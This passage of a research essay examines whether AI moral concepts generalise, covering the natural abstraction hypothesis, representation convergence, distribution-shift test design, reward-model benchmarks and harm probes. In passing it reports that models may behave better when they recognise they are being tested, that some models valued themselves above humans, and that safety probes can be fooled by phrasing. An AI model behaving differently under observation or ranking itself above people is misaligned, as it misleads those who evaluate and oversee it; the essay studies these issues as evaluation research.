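Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, ran a real version of this experiment on two language models. In one task, probes read from a model's activations whether a restaurant review praised or criticized the service. In the training data, the opinion of the food matched the opinion of the service 90% of the time. Klein then tested the probes on reviews in which only the remarks about the food had been rewritten. Among probes statistically tied for the best accuracy, rewriting these remarks moved the "service" score by 54 to 83% of the gap between good and bad service in one model, and by 25 to 63% in the other. So probes that looked equally good on the standard test all partly measured the opinion of the food, but to very different degrees.

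The probes learned whatever links their training data happened to contain. Whether the writer of a product review says "I" is almost unrelated to whether they liked the product, but Klein selected training reviews in which the two were correlated. Probes for negative sentiment learned this link at least as strongly as a link with words like "not", which really are more common in complaints. When the features varied independently in training, the systematic effect mostly disappeared, as in the example with the animals and dolls.

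Restaurant service is not a moral concept, but the problem seems to be general. *Probing the Probes* (2025) also found that accurate concept probes often rely heavily on features that merely accompany the concept.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) found that in image models, deleting the unwanted feature from the activations, which would avoid the need for extra cases, works much less well than training the probe on altered images that separate the features. On a task with photographs of celebrities, deletion scored 22.6 on the paper's measure of improvement and the altered images scored 70.6, because the model had spread the unwanted concept over many redundant directions. Klein had more success removing the unwanted feature before training the probe, but the probe still responded to that feature somewhat.

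All these remedies require somebody to name the unwanted feature. Klein's tests can show that a probe for service isn't measuring food, but they can't detect features that nobody thought to check. This problem is manageable for restaurant reviews but much harder for unprecedented moral cases, because the relevant feature may never have varied in human experience.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

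Still, people learn concepts from a few examples. A toddler who has seen three dogs can usually recognize a fourth, although "dog", "dog or teapot" and "dog seen before Thursday" all fit the first three. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, infer from this that children do nearly all the narrowing down of possible meanings before they hear the word. If so, they only need the examples to choose from a short list.

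John Wentworth thinks the list is short because of how the world is structured. His natural abstraction hypothesis holds that a wide variety of learners will converge on roughly the same concepts. *Alignment By Default* gives the example of a tree. Nearly everything about the positions of its molecules is irrelevant to anything far away, because noise in between wipes that information out. Only a short summary stays relevant at a distance, and the concept "tree" captures it. A learner that can't track every molecule has good reason to use such summaries. Wentworth points out that networks trained only to predict often represent trees simply, with a single neuron or direction.

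As a first check for whether a concept is natural, Wentworth asks whether people can usually grasp it from a few examples without a definition. "Harm" and "unfair" seem to pass, at least for ordinary cases. But children have brains similar to those of the adults who taught them the word, so their success might reflect that similarity rather than the structure of the world, and an AI doesn't have such a brain. Also, people who learned "harm" from the same sorts of examples still disagree about embryos and pigs, so people can grasp a concept quickly and still apply it differently.

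Wentworth and Lorell also prove a theorem about when concepts are guaranteed to translate. Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may use different hidden variables to explain them. They both use variables that account for everything the two parts have in common. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, the parts have nothing more to reveal about each other, so P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) P(*X*₂ | Λ).
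- Redundancy: either part is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions to a good approximation. Any large chunk of the gas is enough to measure it, and once the temperature is known, the details of that chunk don't help predict those of a distant chunk.

By the theorem, Alice can be sure that her variable Λ is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if Λ is a natural latent. Bob's variable must contain all the information that *X*₁ and *X*₂ share. If Λ is a natural latent, it is part of that shared information, so Bob's variable determines it. Conversely, Bob might use *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his variable, so Alice has a guarantee only if each of them determines Λ. An approximate version holds when the conditions are nearly met.

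This makes the hypothesis precise but gives little assurance that Alice's and Bob's moral concepts will match. Natural latents don't always exist. Where they do, Bob's variable determines Alice's, but the function connecting them could be so complicated that no simple probe would find it. Alice and Bob must also agree in their predictions, and it is unclear what predictions would settle a moral question. They could agree about what the simulated mind will output, what happens to the hardware after the deletion, and how many people will protest, while only one of them classifies the deletion as a harm.

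### "Alignment By Default"

The essay bases a possible route to safe AI on this hypothesis. A network first learns to predict a lot of data about the world, including people. Wentworth gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of such systems ends up with a simple representation of human values. He describes values as one component of the information that makes up the concept "human", much as a branching pattern is one component of the concept "tree".

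Developers then train the system further on data about what people want. This data is always a proxy, since people approve of things they misunderstand and raters get tired. A learner could do well either by using its existing representation of human values or by modeling the process that produced the data, including its errors. Wentworth hopes that the data could be good enough to point to human values but too noisy for the learner to work out how it was collected. He concedes that no data may meet both conditions, and gives this second step a 10 to 20% chance of working if the first succeeds. He gives the whole path about a 10% chance in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He thinks the most likely failure is a system that only appears to do what people want.

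In the two-feature example, pretraining would supply the missing animals and dolls. Ordinary text is full of injured dogs and unfeeling mannequins, so the model would have separate features for suffering and human likeness before it saw any labels. This helps a lot, because the learner no longer has to choose among arbitrary mixtures of the two. But suffering and human likeness are both natural concepts, and labels that cover only people and parked cars still fit either. The intended concept must therefore be more natural than any other concept that fits the labels.

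### Objections about culture, data and purpose

Values vary between cultures much more than the concept of a tree does. If different groups of humans, who are such similar learners, form different concepts of purity or honor, it would be surprising if an AI's concepts matched all of theirs. Wentworth has said this is the main kind of argument that makes him doubt whether human values are a natural abstraction. He now distinguishes values from their inputs, which are the things people care about, such as friends, pain or freedom. He has put the probability that the inputs are natural abstractions at 85% or more, but is less sure about the values.

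Others fall back on a weaker hypothesis, that there is a limited set of natural concepts and each culture chooses from it. An AI that had the whole set would then have every culture's concepts. One critic replied that there are infinitely many possible moralities. If that is right, even the weaker hypothesis fails.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that language models reached different moral verdicts depending on the language of the question, but reasoned in much the same way in every language. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges acts by their outcomes, was prominent even in Arabic, Chinese and Russian. The differences between languages did not consistently match the ethical outlooks associated with their speakers. A model can therefore have a fairly uniform approach to ethics that differs from that of the communities it learned from.

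Abstractions also depend on the learner's data and purposes. People who have never seen snow may have no concept of it. Polynesian navigators used concepts that a modern sailor would struggle to follow. Somebody with enough computing power to model the air currents around a spinning coin has less use for the concept of a fair toss. Wentworth replies that people brought to a snowy place will immediately recognize snow as a distinct thing, and that the data will outweigh differences in starting assumptions over a very wide range of them. He makes an exception for AIs with so much hardware that they can use concepts too large for a human brain.

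The reply about snow works less well for moral concepts. Someone who meets a simulated mind for the first time might recognize it at once as a new kind of thing, but they can't tell from this whether deleting it is wrong. Similarly, in the case of the transplant patient in Armstrong's account of model splintering, learning that features can occur separately doesn't settle which of them matters.

### The ontology objection

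A system's ontology is the set of basic things and categories it uses to model the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who prominently argues that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, expects an AI's ontology to differ from ours in the places that matter. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth identifies this expectation as the main difference between Yudkowsky's views and his own. If natural abstraction fails badly, he writes, then an AI can't faithfully represent an instruction, a human value or even the concept "human", and a 99% chance of doom would be reasonable. He puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right on this point at 10 to 20%.

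Yudkowsky took a more graded view in his reply to the essay. He wouldn't be surprised to find recognizable thoughts about electrons in an AI, since electrons are part of the environment that everyone has to predict. He expects bigger differences in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. An AI might have no concept that matches "easy to understand", because ease isn't a property of the environment. He considers human values heavily reflective, since things like pain, delight and control over one's own life are partly facts about human minds.

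A commenter described how such a mismatch could stay hidden. In the example, a system models the world entirely as quantum fields, and developers successfully train it to predict a philosopher's moral judgments. But it may have learned to predict the sound waves in one part of the philosopher's study. While the philosopher sits there talking, the sound waves match the judgments and the system passes every test. When the philosopher leaves, the sound waves are still a well-defined target, but they no longer have anything to do with ethics. They are a proxy, like human likeness in the example above.

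Another commenter answered that developers test on data held out from training, and would adjust a system that failed there. This catches proxies that fail on the held-out data. It doesn't catch one that fails only in situations where no philosopher has given a verdict, since there is nothing to compare the system's output with. (Whether a powerful agent would tend to end up in such situations is a separate question.)

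A better reply is that an AI has to represent human values to predict humans. People use their ideas of what they value to decide what to do, so anything that predicts their words and actions well would benefit from having those ideas too. The same goes for their half-formed ideas of what they would value after more thought, just as knowing the right answer to a math problem makes it easier to predict students' mistakes. This argument is convincing for ordinary life, but an unprecedented case may have no right answer for those half-formed ideas to approximate. One skeptic in the discussion argued roughly that what we think we want and what we would endorse on reflection may both be too incoherent to extend very far.

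The strong form of the ontology objection looks wrong for current language models. They learn from human text, and Yu and colleagues found that simple directions in the models' activations separate care, fairness and the other moral foundations. This doesn't rule out Yudkowsky's milder version, because those directions were tested on everyday posts.

### Whether different models converge

If the structure of the world determines which concepts a learner forms, models with different designs and training data should form the same ones. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models improve, their representations approach a shared statistical model of reality, even when one model learns from images and another from text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming".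 *Semantic Convergence* (2025) found that groups of features for the same semantic concept correspond across language models, most strongly in the middle layers.

Much of this evidence is weaker than it first appeared. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that common similarity scores rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. Wider models have more dimensions in which chance resemblances can occur. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report only the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items, so that one model's activations for a picture of a cat might be paired with another's for the word "bridge", and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled pairs produced. The apparent convergence in overall geometry largely disappeared. The representations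 still matched in which items were nearest to each other, but not in how far apart the items were.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) disputes part of this, arguing that the disappearance can come from how the correction treats the search over layers, which would leave overall convergence an open question. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), by contrast, reports that untrained language models with random weights had a similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, so much of the resemblance seems to come from shared architecture. The remaining similarity was concentrated in the processing of input, before the models reach a decision. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the hypothesis without first specifying what counts as the same representation. A very permissive standard makes convergence almost trivial on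 a finite sample, and a very strict one makes it impossible for models of different widths.

Agreement among models about which cases are neighbors is still useful. In the two-feature example, the suffering person at (1, 3) is 1 unit from the unfeeling doll and 3 units from the suffering animal. A model that gave suffering ten times the weight would put the person at (10, 3), much closer to the animal than to the doll. If many independently trained models placed the animal nearer, this would be some evidence that grouping by suffering reflects how the world is structured, though it wouldn't show whether people group cases the same way. The test would have to include animals and dolls, or better, simulated minds, because models that agree about the neighbors of cats and bridges may not agree about those.

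### Whether the evidence covers moral concepts

The broadest evidence on moral concepts comes from Yu and colleagues, who studied 14 models in four families from three developers. The directions for moral foundations worked in every base model, typically best for authority and worst for loyalty. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts this sort of result. But developers' choices also affected the representations, since later training as assistants changed them differently in different families. This training sharpened the representation of care in one Llama model and of sanctity in the Mistral model, and blurred all five foundations in the smallest Qwen model.

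The models also learned from similar material, huge amounts of human writing, so it is hard to tell whether they converged on something in the world or on habits of human text. Reblitz-Richardson found partial overlap among moral directions in all three models tested, but these came from one lab and had comparable training data. The most consistent pairing was between care and sanctity, which moral foundations theory puts in separate groups. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the structure to the statistics of the text, and notes that the overlap might reflect general emotional intensity rather than anything specifically moral. A more informative experiment would train models on text from very different societies, or on text with all discussion of animals removed, and compare their directions on cases that separate the features.

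Models can also converge on values that people reject. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then gave each outcome the numerical utility that best explained a model's choices. Larger models had more consistent preferences, and their utilities were more alike. Yet in some cases a model valued itself above humans. The models date from early 2025 or before, and answers to forced choices may not predict behavior. But some of the outcomes were fairly new kinds of situations, and the models' agreement with each other about these did not guarantee that people would agree with them.

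### The premise in dispute

Hardly anyone in this debate denies the first two premises. The two-feature example shows that concepts can fit the same cases and differ on others, and Klein's probes did both in practice. The dispute is about the third premise, that nothing favors the intended concept over its rivals.

As a claim about the labels alone, this premise is true whenever the labels never separate the features. Wentworth answers that learners also have the regularities in everything else they have read, and that these, together with a preference for simple summaries, rule out most rival concepts. This is a good answer for "tree", and probably for "pain", "person" and "death". A capable model is therefore unlikely to have a gerrymandered concept of harm.

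Ordinary cases don't decide between equally natural ways of extending a concept. In Carlsmith's pig example, the rule against causing agony could extend by capacity to suffer or by membership in a community, and both versions are simple and common in human writing. Objective moral truths, if they exist, could favor one version. Humans, AIs and extraterrestrials might then reach the same moral conclusions, just as they would all accept a correct mathematical proof. *Against Coercion* (2026) gives this only a decent chance, because it is unclear how anyone would discover such truths. An AI that did discover them would disagree with people wherever people are mistaken. Without such truths, the choice depends on which version the labels, later training or human correction happen to support. A model could have excellent concepts of minds, pain and death, and its concept of harm could still either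 apply to a simulated mind or not.

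## How tests of generalization are built, and what they show about reward models

If ordinary cases don't settle how a concept extends, researchers have to test it on cases unlike the ones the model learned it from. A systematic difference between the training cases and the test cases is called a distribution shift. How researchers build the shift determines what they can learn from the test.

### Six ways to build a shift

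Suppose a developer has trained a readout for harm on stories about people. There are at least six ways to test it further:

| Design | Example | What it isolates | What it leaves confounded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold out a whole domain | Train on crime, test on medicine | Whether anything transfers between domains | A shallow cue, such as angry language, may work in both |
| Train on easy cases, test on hard ones | Train on assaults, test on a doctor who hides a grim prognosis | Whether the readout copes with less obvious harms | The model may not understand the case, or people may disagree about it |
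| Change the wording, keep the moral facts | Turn a plain account of a locked warehouse into official prose | Sensitivity to style | The new version may add or drop a fact |
| Change one moral fact, keep the wording | "He took her car", with or without "at her request" | Whether the readout responds to that fact | The changed words may be a cue in themselves |
| Break a correlation present in training | Train on suffering people, test on suffering animals and unfeeling dolls | Which of two features the readout follows | A third feature may still accompany one of them |
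| Write cases with no precedent | A mind with a thousand copies, which vote to delete one | Whether the model can manage without a remembered answer | Such cases also tend to be longer, stranger and harder |

Rewording a moral scenario without changing its moral content is difficult. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) rewrote accounts of personal conflicts to include self-criticism or appeals to what other people think, and the models' verdicts shifted. But a narrator who adds "I always do this" changes the tone and also admits to a pattern of behavior, and the paper acknowledges that its edits mix new moral evidence with rhetoric.

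A cleaner test adds text that has no bearing on the case, so that any change of verdict is a mistake. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) did this with posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Without distractors, the small model Qwen3-4B gave an average probability of 49% to blaming the narrator. This fell to 22% with emotionally neutral distractors and 12% with negative ones. GPT-4.1's average barely changed, from 6% to between 5% and 6%.

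### What counts as new to a model that has read so much

A moral case can be new to a probe or scoring layer without being new to the underlying model. Researchers can rarely be sure that a case is new to the model, because someone may have written about something similar. But a probe or scoring layer has its own, far smaller training set, and its makers know what is in it. They can therefore show that a case about a simulated mind is out of distribution for the probe or scoring layer, even if the model was trained on hundreds of stories about such minds. A good result then shows that the probe or scoring layer uses what the model had already learned, not that the model could handle something humanity has never considered.

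Statistics offers limited help with the latter. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, point out that standard corrections for a shift cover only the differences that a model's representation captures. They miss differences in who labeled the texts, for example, and any information the representation has lost. Lin and colleagues derive a bound on how badly a model might do given such hidden differences. But the bound assumes overlap, meaning that any text that could occur among the new cases could also have occurred among the old ones. A truly unprecedented case violates this assumption, so the bound does not apply to it.

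Contamination occurs when a model has seen the test itself during training. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that 66 used fixed sets of cases, which newer models may have trained on. If the training text is public, researchers can search it for the test items. Otherwise, they can compare scores on items published before and after the model's training ended, give the model half an item to see if it supplies the rest word for word, or change a detail so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. These checks detect exposure to the item itself, but not to philosophy papers with the same structure.

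One remedy is to build the test on invented facts. A test writer could describe a species that finds touch agonizing and solitude pleasant, then ask the model whether it is kind to hug a member who looks lonely. The stated facts imply that the hug is unkind, even though most of what the model has read about hugs suggests otherwise.

A chatbot may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better as a result. Researchers can present the same case as an exam question and as part of a routine work task, then compare the responses. They can also look for mentions of testing in the model's written reasoning, but finding none is weak evidence that the model didn't recognize the test. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) notes that developers increasingly release generated summaries of that reasoning instead of the original. A reward model only outputs a score, so it is less likely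 to try to look good in a test, but its scores can still depend on whether a text looks like a benchmark item.

### Early tests of reward models

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, built 69 distribution shifts to test reward models that judge which of two responses follows an instruction better. They wanted to know whether such models would judge well in areas where people can't check the results. Nobody can test this directly, so they used comparable shifts where people can check.

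Some of the shifts were large. After training on Python programming questions, a reward model built on LLaMA-30B chose the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. Other shifts tested for particular mistakes, and the models did much worse on these. They often preferred a blatantly disobedient response if the instruction mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying. They also preferred accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones.

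The reward model seemed to favor responses that resemble ordinary internet text. Clymer and colleagues compared it with a rule that always picks the response that is more predictable to the original language model. The reward model picked the same response as this rule on 70% of the test examples, but picked the correct response on only 66%. It is unclear why it matched the rule so often. The reward model could have learned the rule from the training data, where the rule worked fairly well, but how well the rule worked there did little to predict how often the model later made the same mistakes.

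The study also introduced a useful way to keep score. Let *S* be the accuracy on the new cases after training on the old ones, *Z* the accuracy of the predictable-text rule, and *T* the accuracy after training on examples of the new cases, which stands in for what the model is capable of. Then

elicitation = *S* / *T*, and differential elicitation = (*S* − *Z*) / *T*

If *S* is 75%, *Z* is 60% and *T* is 90%, elicitation is 83%, but differential elicitation is only 17% out of a possible 33%. Training on the old cases therefore produced half of the achievable improvement over the simple rule.

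Clymer and colleagues selected 15 shifts as a benchmark. On these, ordinary training had an average differential elicitation of 4%, compared with the 48% that would have matched the model's capability. The best method, a readout based on the difference of means, reached 12%, but was close to or worse than chance on six of the shifts. Larger models did better on the shifts that were merely large, but did not improve on average on those that probed for mistakes. The models are now very old, so these percentages are mostly of historical interest. The contrast still matters because the 84% on history questions would have looked like proof that the model had learned to judge whether a response follows instructions.

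### Moral cases and the hard test sets of ETHICS

ETHICS, a benchmark from *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), tests moral judgment with more than 130,000 short scenarios, according to *Prompt and Prejudice* (2024). The scenarios cover justice, duties, virtues, utilitarianism and commonsense morality, and each area has a normal and a hard test set. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* described the performance of the language models of the time as "low but promising" after training on the benchmark's own examples.

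Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, ran 27 models on ETHICS and other social tests, and examined five prominent reward models closely. These five got 70 to 75% of the ETHICS comparisons right, and none lost more than 3.3 percentage points on the hard sets. This small gap isn't really evidence of generalization from easy to hard cases. The hard sets are a shift for a model trained on the normal ones, but these reward models had learned from general preference data, so both sets were new to them. The gap mostly shows that the two sets were about equally difficult.

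The averages also hide large differences. The five models scored 93 to 98% on virtue but 42 to 56% on utilitarianism, where the task is to pick the more pleasant of two situations. INF-ORM-70B scored highest of the five on a standard reward-model benchmark but below chance on utilitarianism. These results don't necessarily mean that reward models understand character but not consequences.

That conclusion would be wrong, because all five scored 69 to 79% on the normal utilitarian cases when the prompt asked for a pleasant situation. On properly matched pairs of commonsense cases, an explicit instruction raised INF-ORM-70B's score from 39% to nearly 100%. Rephrasing the prompt had a far bigger effect than moving from normal to hard cases. If a reward model gives a bizarre ranking of two ways to treat a simulated mind, researchers should try several prompts before concluding that its concept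 of harm is at fault.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez also used Moral Stories, a set of paired stories that share a situation and an intention. The character follows a social norm in one story and breaks it in the other. The researchers removed the sentence stating the norm, and the five models still preferred the norm-following story 88 to 95% of the time. The paired stories come close to differing in only one moral fact, but each also describes what happened afterward, so a preference for happy endings could produce some of the same choices.

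### New wording, new tastes and broken correlations

Robustness to new wording depends partly on how a reward model computes its score. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared the usual type, which has a scoring layer, with an implicit reward model. The latter scores an answer by how much likelier the language model has become to write it during training:

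*r*(*x*, *y*) = β ln( π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*) )

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, π₀ and π are the probabilities before and after training, and β is a constant. Razin and colleagues trained both types of model to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both were always right on the original answers. On reworded answers with the same meaning, models with a scoring layer were still always right, but the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time.

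Suppose training changes only the scoring layer and leaves the activations *h* alone. Then a training step on one pair of answers changes the score of any other answer by

Δ*r* = *c* *h*(new) · (*h*(preferred) − *h*(rejected)), with *c* positive

A reward model's scoring layer takes only the model's activations as input. A paraphrase has similar activations to the original, so when training changes the original's score, the paraphrase's score changes in the same direction. The score of an implicit reward model depends on the particular words, and making one phrasing more likely can make another less likely. In a model with a scoring layer, whether a preference against killing extends to deleting a simulated mind depends on how the model's activations represent the deletion.

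The implicit models did at least as well as the others when the subject changed from general conversation to mathematics and code. A model can therefore pass a test of one kind of shift and fail a test of another.

Reward models with a scoring layer can also be sensitive to changes in wording. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reviews an experiment in which accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.3% when the prompts were in other languages, and to 65.7% when random words replaced some of the words in the answers. The drop for translation is better evidence of sensitivity to wording, since random replacements can destroy the meaning.

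The standard for a good answer can also vary from one request to the next. In *RMGAP* (2026), a terse legal definition of armed robbery is the right answer to one prompt, while a chatty explanation is right for someone running a safety workshop for teenagers. Each request is worded three ways. Four reward models tested on the benchmark averaged 65 to 70%.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest test that breaks a correlation, and it used language models without a separate reward model. Each model saw a list of a user's past choices between AI tools. For example, a user might always choose a tool that avoids harm and writes formally over one that promotes justice and writes informally. The model then had to predict whether the user would choose a harm-avoiding informal tool or a justice-promoting formal one.

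Nine models followed the value in only 30% of cases and the superficial feature in the rest. They did no better with 40 examples than with five. Reasoning step by step lowered the figure to 25%, and explicitly telling them to follow the underlying value raised it only to 33%.

As Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge, the examples fit either reading equally well, so following the style is not in itself a mistake. The result with explicit instructions is harder to justify. It would still be useful to know how often people would infer the value from the same list. People predicted the matching choice 91% of the time, but only after being told which value the user preferred. The nine models, which include GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are well behind current ones.

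### MoralReason and scenarios from the same source

Some researchers train a model to extend a moral outlook and then test whether it does. *MoralReason* (An and Du 2026, first released in November 2025) starts with 680 ambiguous scenarios from the MoralChoice dataset, each with two possible actions. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through every scenario as a utilitarian, as a deontologist (someone who judges acts by duties and prohibitions) and as a virtue ethicist, and An and Du used its choices as the correct answers.

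An and Du kept the 171 scenarios where the three outlooks conflicted. In one, a wounded enemy soldier can't fight now but soon will. The utilitarian answer is to kill him, while under the other two outlooks it is to spare him. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on the first 119 scenarios and tested it on the last 50. They did a separate training run for each outlook, in which the model got 3 points for choosing the outlook's action and −1 for choosing the other, plus up to 2 points for using the outlook's vocabulary.

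The alignment score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 for utilitarianism and from 0.207 to 0.657 for deontology. Training for virtue ethics did not raise the score above its initial 0.586.

These are not gains in the share of correct decisions. If *s* is the share of decisions that match an outlook, its alignment score is

exp(*s* / τ) / (the sum of the same expression over all three outlooks)

A small τ magnifies differences. When τ is 0.1, for example, shares of 70%, 50% and 50% become scores of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. An and Du also report the best score each model reached during training, measured on the same 50 scenarios. The deontological model peaked halfway through training and then got worse, so someone who had to choose when to stop training without seeing the test results might have ended up with a lower score.

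The bigger issue is that the 50 scenarios are too similar to the 119 to be more than an ordinary held-out test, in the sense used here. An and Du call them out of distribution, but their definition only requires that no scenario appear in both sets. Both sets come from MoralChoice, which draws on ten moral rules proposed by the philosopher Bernard Gert, according to *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* The scenarios also have the same format and passed the same filter, and the same model supplied their answers.

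The model could have learned utilitarian reasoning, or it could have learned to choose whichever action breaks a rule. Choosing to kill the soldier is consistent with both. Telling them apart would require scenarios where breaking the rule also makes things worse overall. A habit of picking the first option might also account for part of that gain, since the first of the two actions was the deontological choice in about 75% of the scenarios in the published breakdown.

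The model's explanations don't establish what drives its choices, because it earned points for utilitarian vocabulary, which encourages that language whatever the reason for the choice. Those points can't make a wrong choice score higher than a right one, since a wrong choice earns at most 1 and a right one at least 3. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that 13 language models overwhelmingly justified their choices in the language of mature moral reasoning, and that some models' justifications didn't match the actions they chose.

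### Why agreement on tidy vignettes is weak evidence

Most of these tests give the model a short account in which nearly every detail matters. Snoswell and colleagues call this moral packaging and compare it to doing 99% of the work for the model. A vignette about the locked warehouse would mention the lock in its first sentence. An AI managing the building might have to notice the lock in a locksmith's invoice, among thousands of other invoices, and realize that it concerned the night shift. By their count, only one of the 69 papers made models search a raw stream of information for what matters morally.

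*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people who had no expertise in ethics. On vignettes from published datasets, the models generally did better. GPT-4o was ahead on four of five aspects of moral competence, according to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*. Kilov and colleagues then wrote new scenarios that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded words. On these scenarios, the models lost their advantage, and several did worse than people.

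However, the new scenarios were both unpublished and cluttered, so either the lack of a remembered answer or the clutter could explain the drop. Adding clutter to the published vignettes and writing new ones without it would show how much each contributed.

Three quarters of the 69 surveyed papers graded models against a reference answer, often the verdicts of crowdworkers. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral problems, and that pooling their verdicts can produce answers that contradict each other. They prefer to ask whether a model's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether it can give adequate reasons, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are reasonable. None of the papers checked whether the reasons a model gave actually produced its verdict. All but eight posed problems that a human would face,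 so the papers offer little evidence about situations peculiar to AIs.

MoReBench tries to grade models' reasoning rather than their verdicts. Experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, and a language model checks which ones an answer meets. Models met more than 80% of the criteria for avoiding harmful outcomes, but fewer than half of those for weighing considerations against each other. A test of verdicts would miss this weakness in a model that picks the safe option without weighing anything. However, the automated grader can make mistakes, and some of the scenarios come from earlier datasets, so models may have seen them in training.

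### A specification for a good test

A good test of whether a harm readout extends to a new kind of subject would need the following:

- Training set: ordinary cases, published in full, that vary suffering, human likeness, bodily injury and emotional tone separately. The researchers should finish the readout before anyone writes the test cases.
- Shift: one announced change at a time. To test a new subject, keep the plot, length and wording of a familiar case and replace only the subject. Write tidy and cluttered versions of each, and include invented facts that reverse the usual associations.
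- Human comparison: people judge the same texts in the same format, and some of them do it again a week later. The researchers report how well one person's verdicts predict another's.
- Baselines: chance, the predictable-text rule, and a classifier that only counts words. For an upper limit, train a fresh readout on some of the new cases and test it on the others.
- Controls: several prompts, both orders of any two options, and edits of similar size that change nothing of moral importance. Choose the final version of the readout on cases outside the test set, and report the worst category alongside the average.

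Suppose the readout matches individual people's verdicts 92% of the time on new cases about humans, but only 71% of the time on cases about simulated minds. If one person's verdict on the simulated minds also predicts another's only 71% of the time, the readout does about as well as a person would. If people instead agree 90% of the time and a fresh readout reaches 88%, the activations contain a usable distinction that the original readout missed. If the fresh readout also reaches only 71%, the model may not represent the distinction at all, or may represent it in a form that this kind of readout can't use.

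## Probes for harm and morality on unfamiliar data

A probe does not change the model's activations, so its mistakes are easier to trace than those of a reward model. Most of the evidence comes from probes meant to detect harmful requests, such as a request for help making a bomb, before a chatbot answers them. Harmful requests are a much narrower concept than harm in general, but researchers have tested these probes on many kinds of new data.

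### "False Sense of Security"

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each probe used the last-layer activations of a prompt's last token and learned to separate a set of harmful requests from a set of ordinary ones. On held-out prompts from the same two sets, the probes were right more than 98% of the time.

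The researchers then tested probes on datasets that had played no part in training. Dolly contains ordinary instructions, while HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests. The table gives the share of prompts that the probes flagged as harmful, as a range across the seven models:

| Harmful prompts used in training | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
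| BeaverTailsEval | 12–21% | 11–31% | 12–43% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 5–11% | 0–8% | 0–15% |

In 24 of the 28 tests on harmful prompts, the probe caught less than a third of the prompts. Larger models didn't help. When trained on BeaverTailsEval, the probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model caught 13% of the HarmBench prompts, while the probe on the 8-billion-parameter version caught 29%.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first compared them with a classifier that only counts words and short runs of words. This classifier scored between 84 and 100% on familiar data, usually above 95%. Vocabulary alone was therefore almost enough to pass the test on familiar data, although this doesn't prove that the probes relied on vocabulary.

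In a more convincing experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless and keep the grammar, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63 to 92% of these requests as harmful. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions, the probes classified 83 to 100% of them correctly. The probes also flagged 40 to 80% of the harmless questions in XSTest, a test set that includes questions such as how to kill a Python process. They conclude that the probes had learned typical phrasings and trigger words instead of harmfulness.

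The bread result supports this well. As in the example with suffering people and parked cars, the training data contained few or no cases that separated the two features, because the ordinary requests weren't phrased like the harmful ones. The rewording result is weaker evidence, because a probe that classified everything unfamiliar as harmless would also get the reworded requests right. The near-zero scores on HarmBench suggest that some probes did roughly that. Rewording the original harmful requests in the same way and checking whether the probes still flagged them would help distinguish the two explanations.

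The models did far better than their probes. When asked directly whether a prompt was safe, three of them answered correctly for 96.5 to 100% of the prompts in each dataset. Wang and colleagues therefore attribute the failures to the probes, not to the models' understanding. The harmful requests in these public datasets are often obvious, and the models may have seen some of them in training, so the figures probably overstate how well the models would judge a subtle or new case. But they show that a probe can fail on prompts that the model itself classifies correctly.

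### Whether the threshold was to blame

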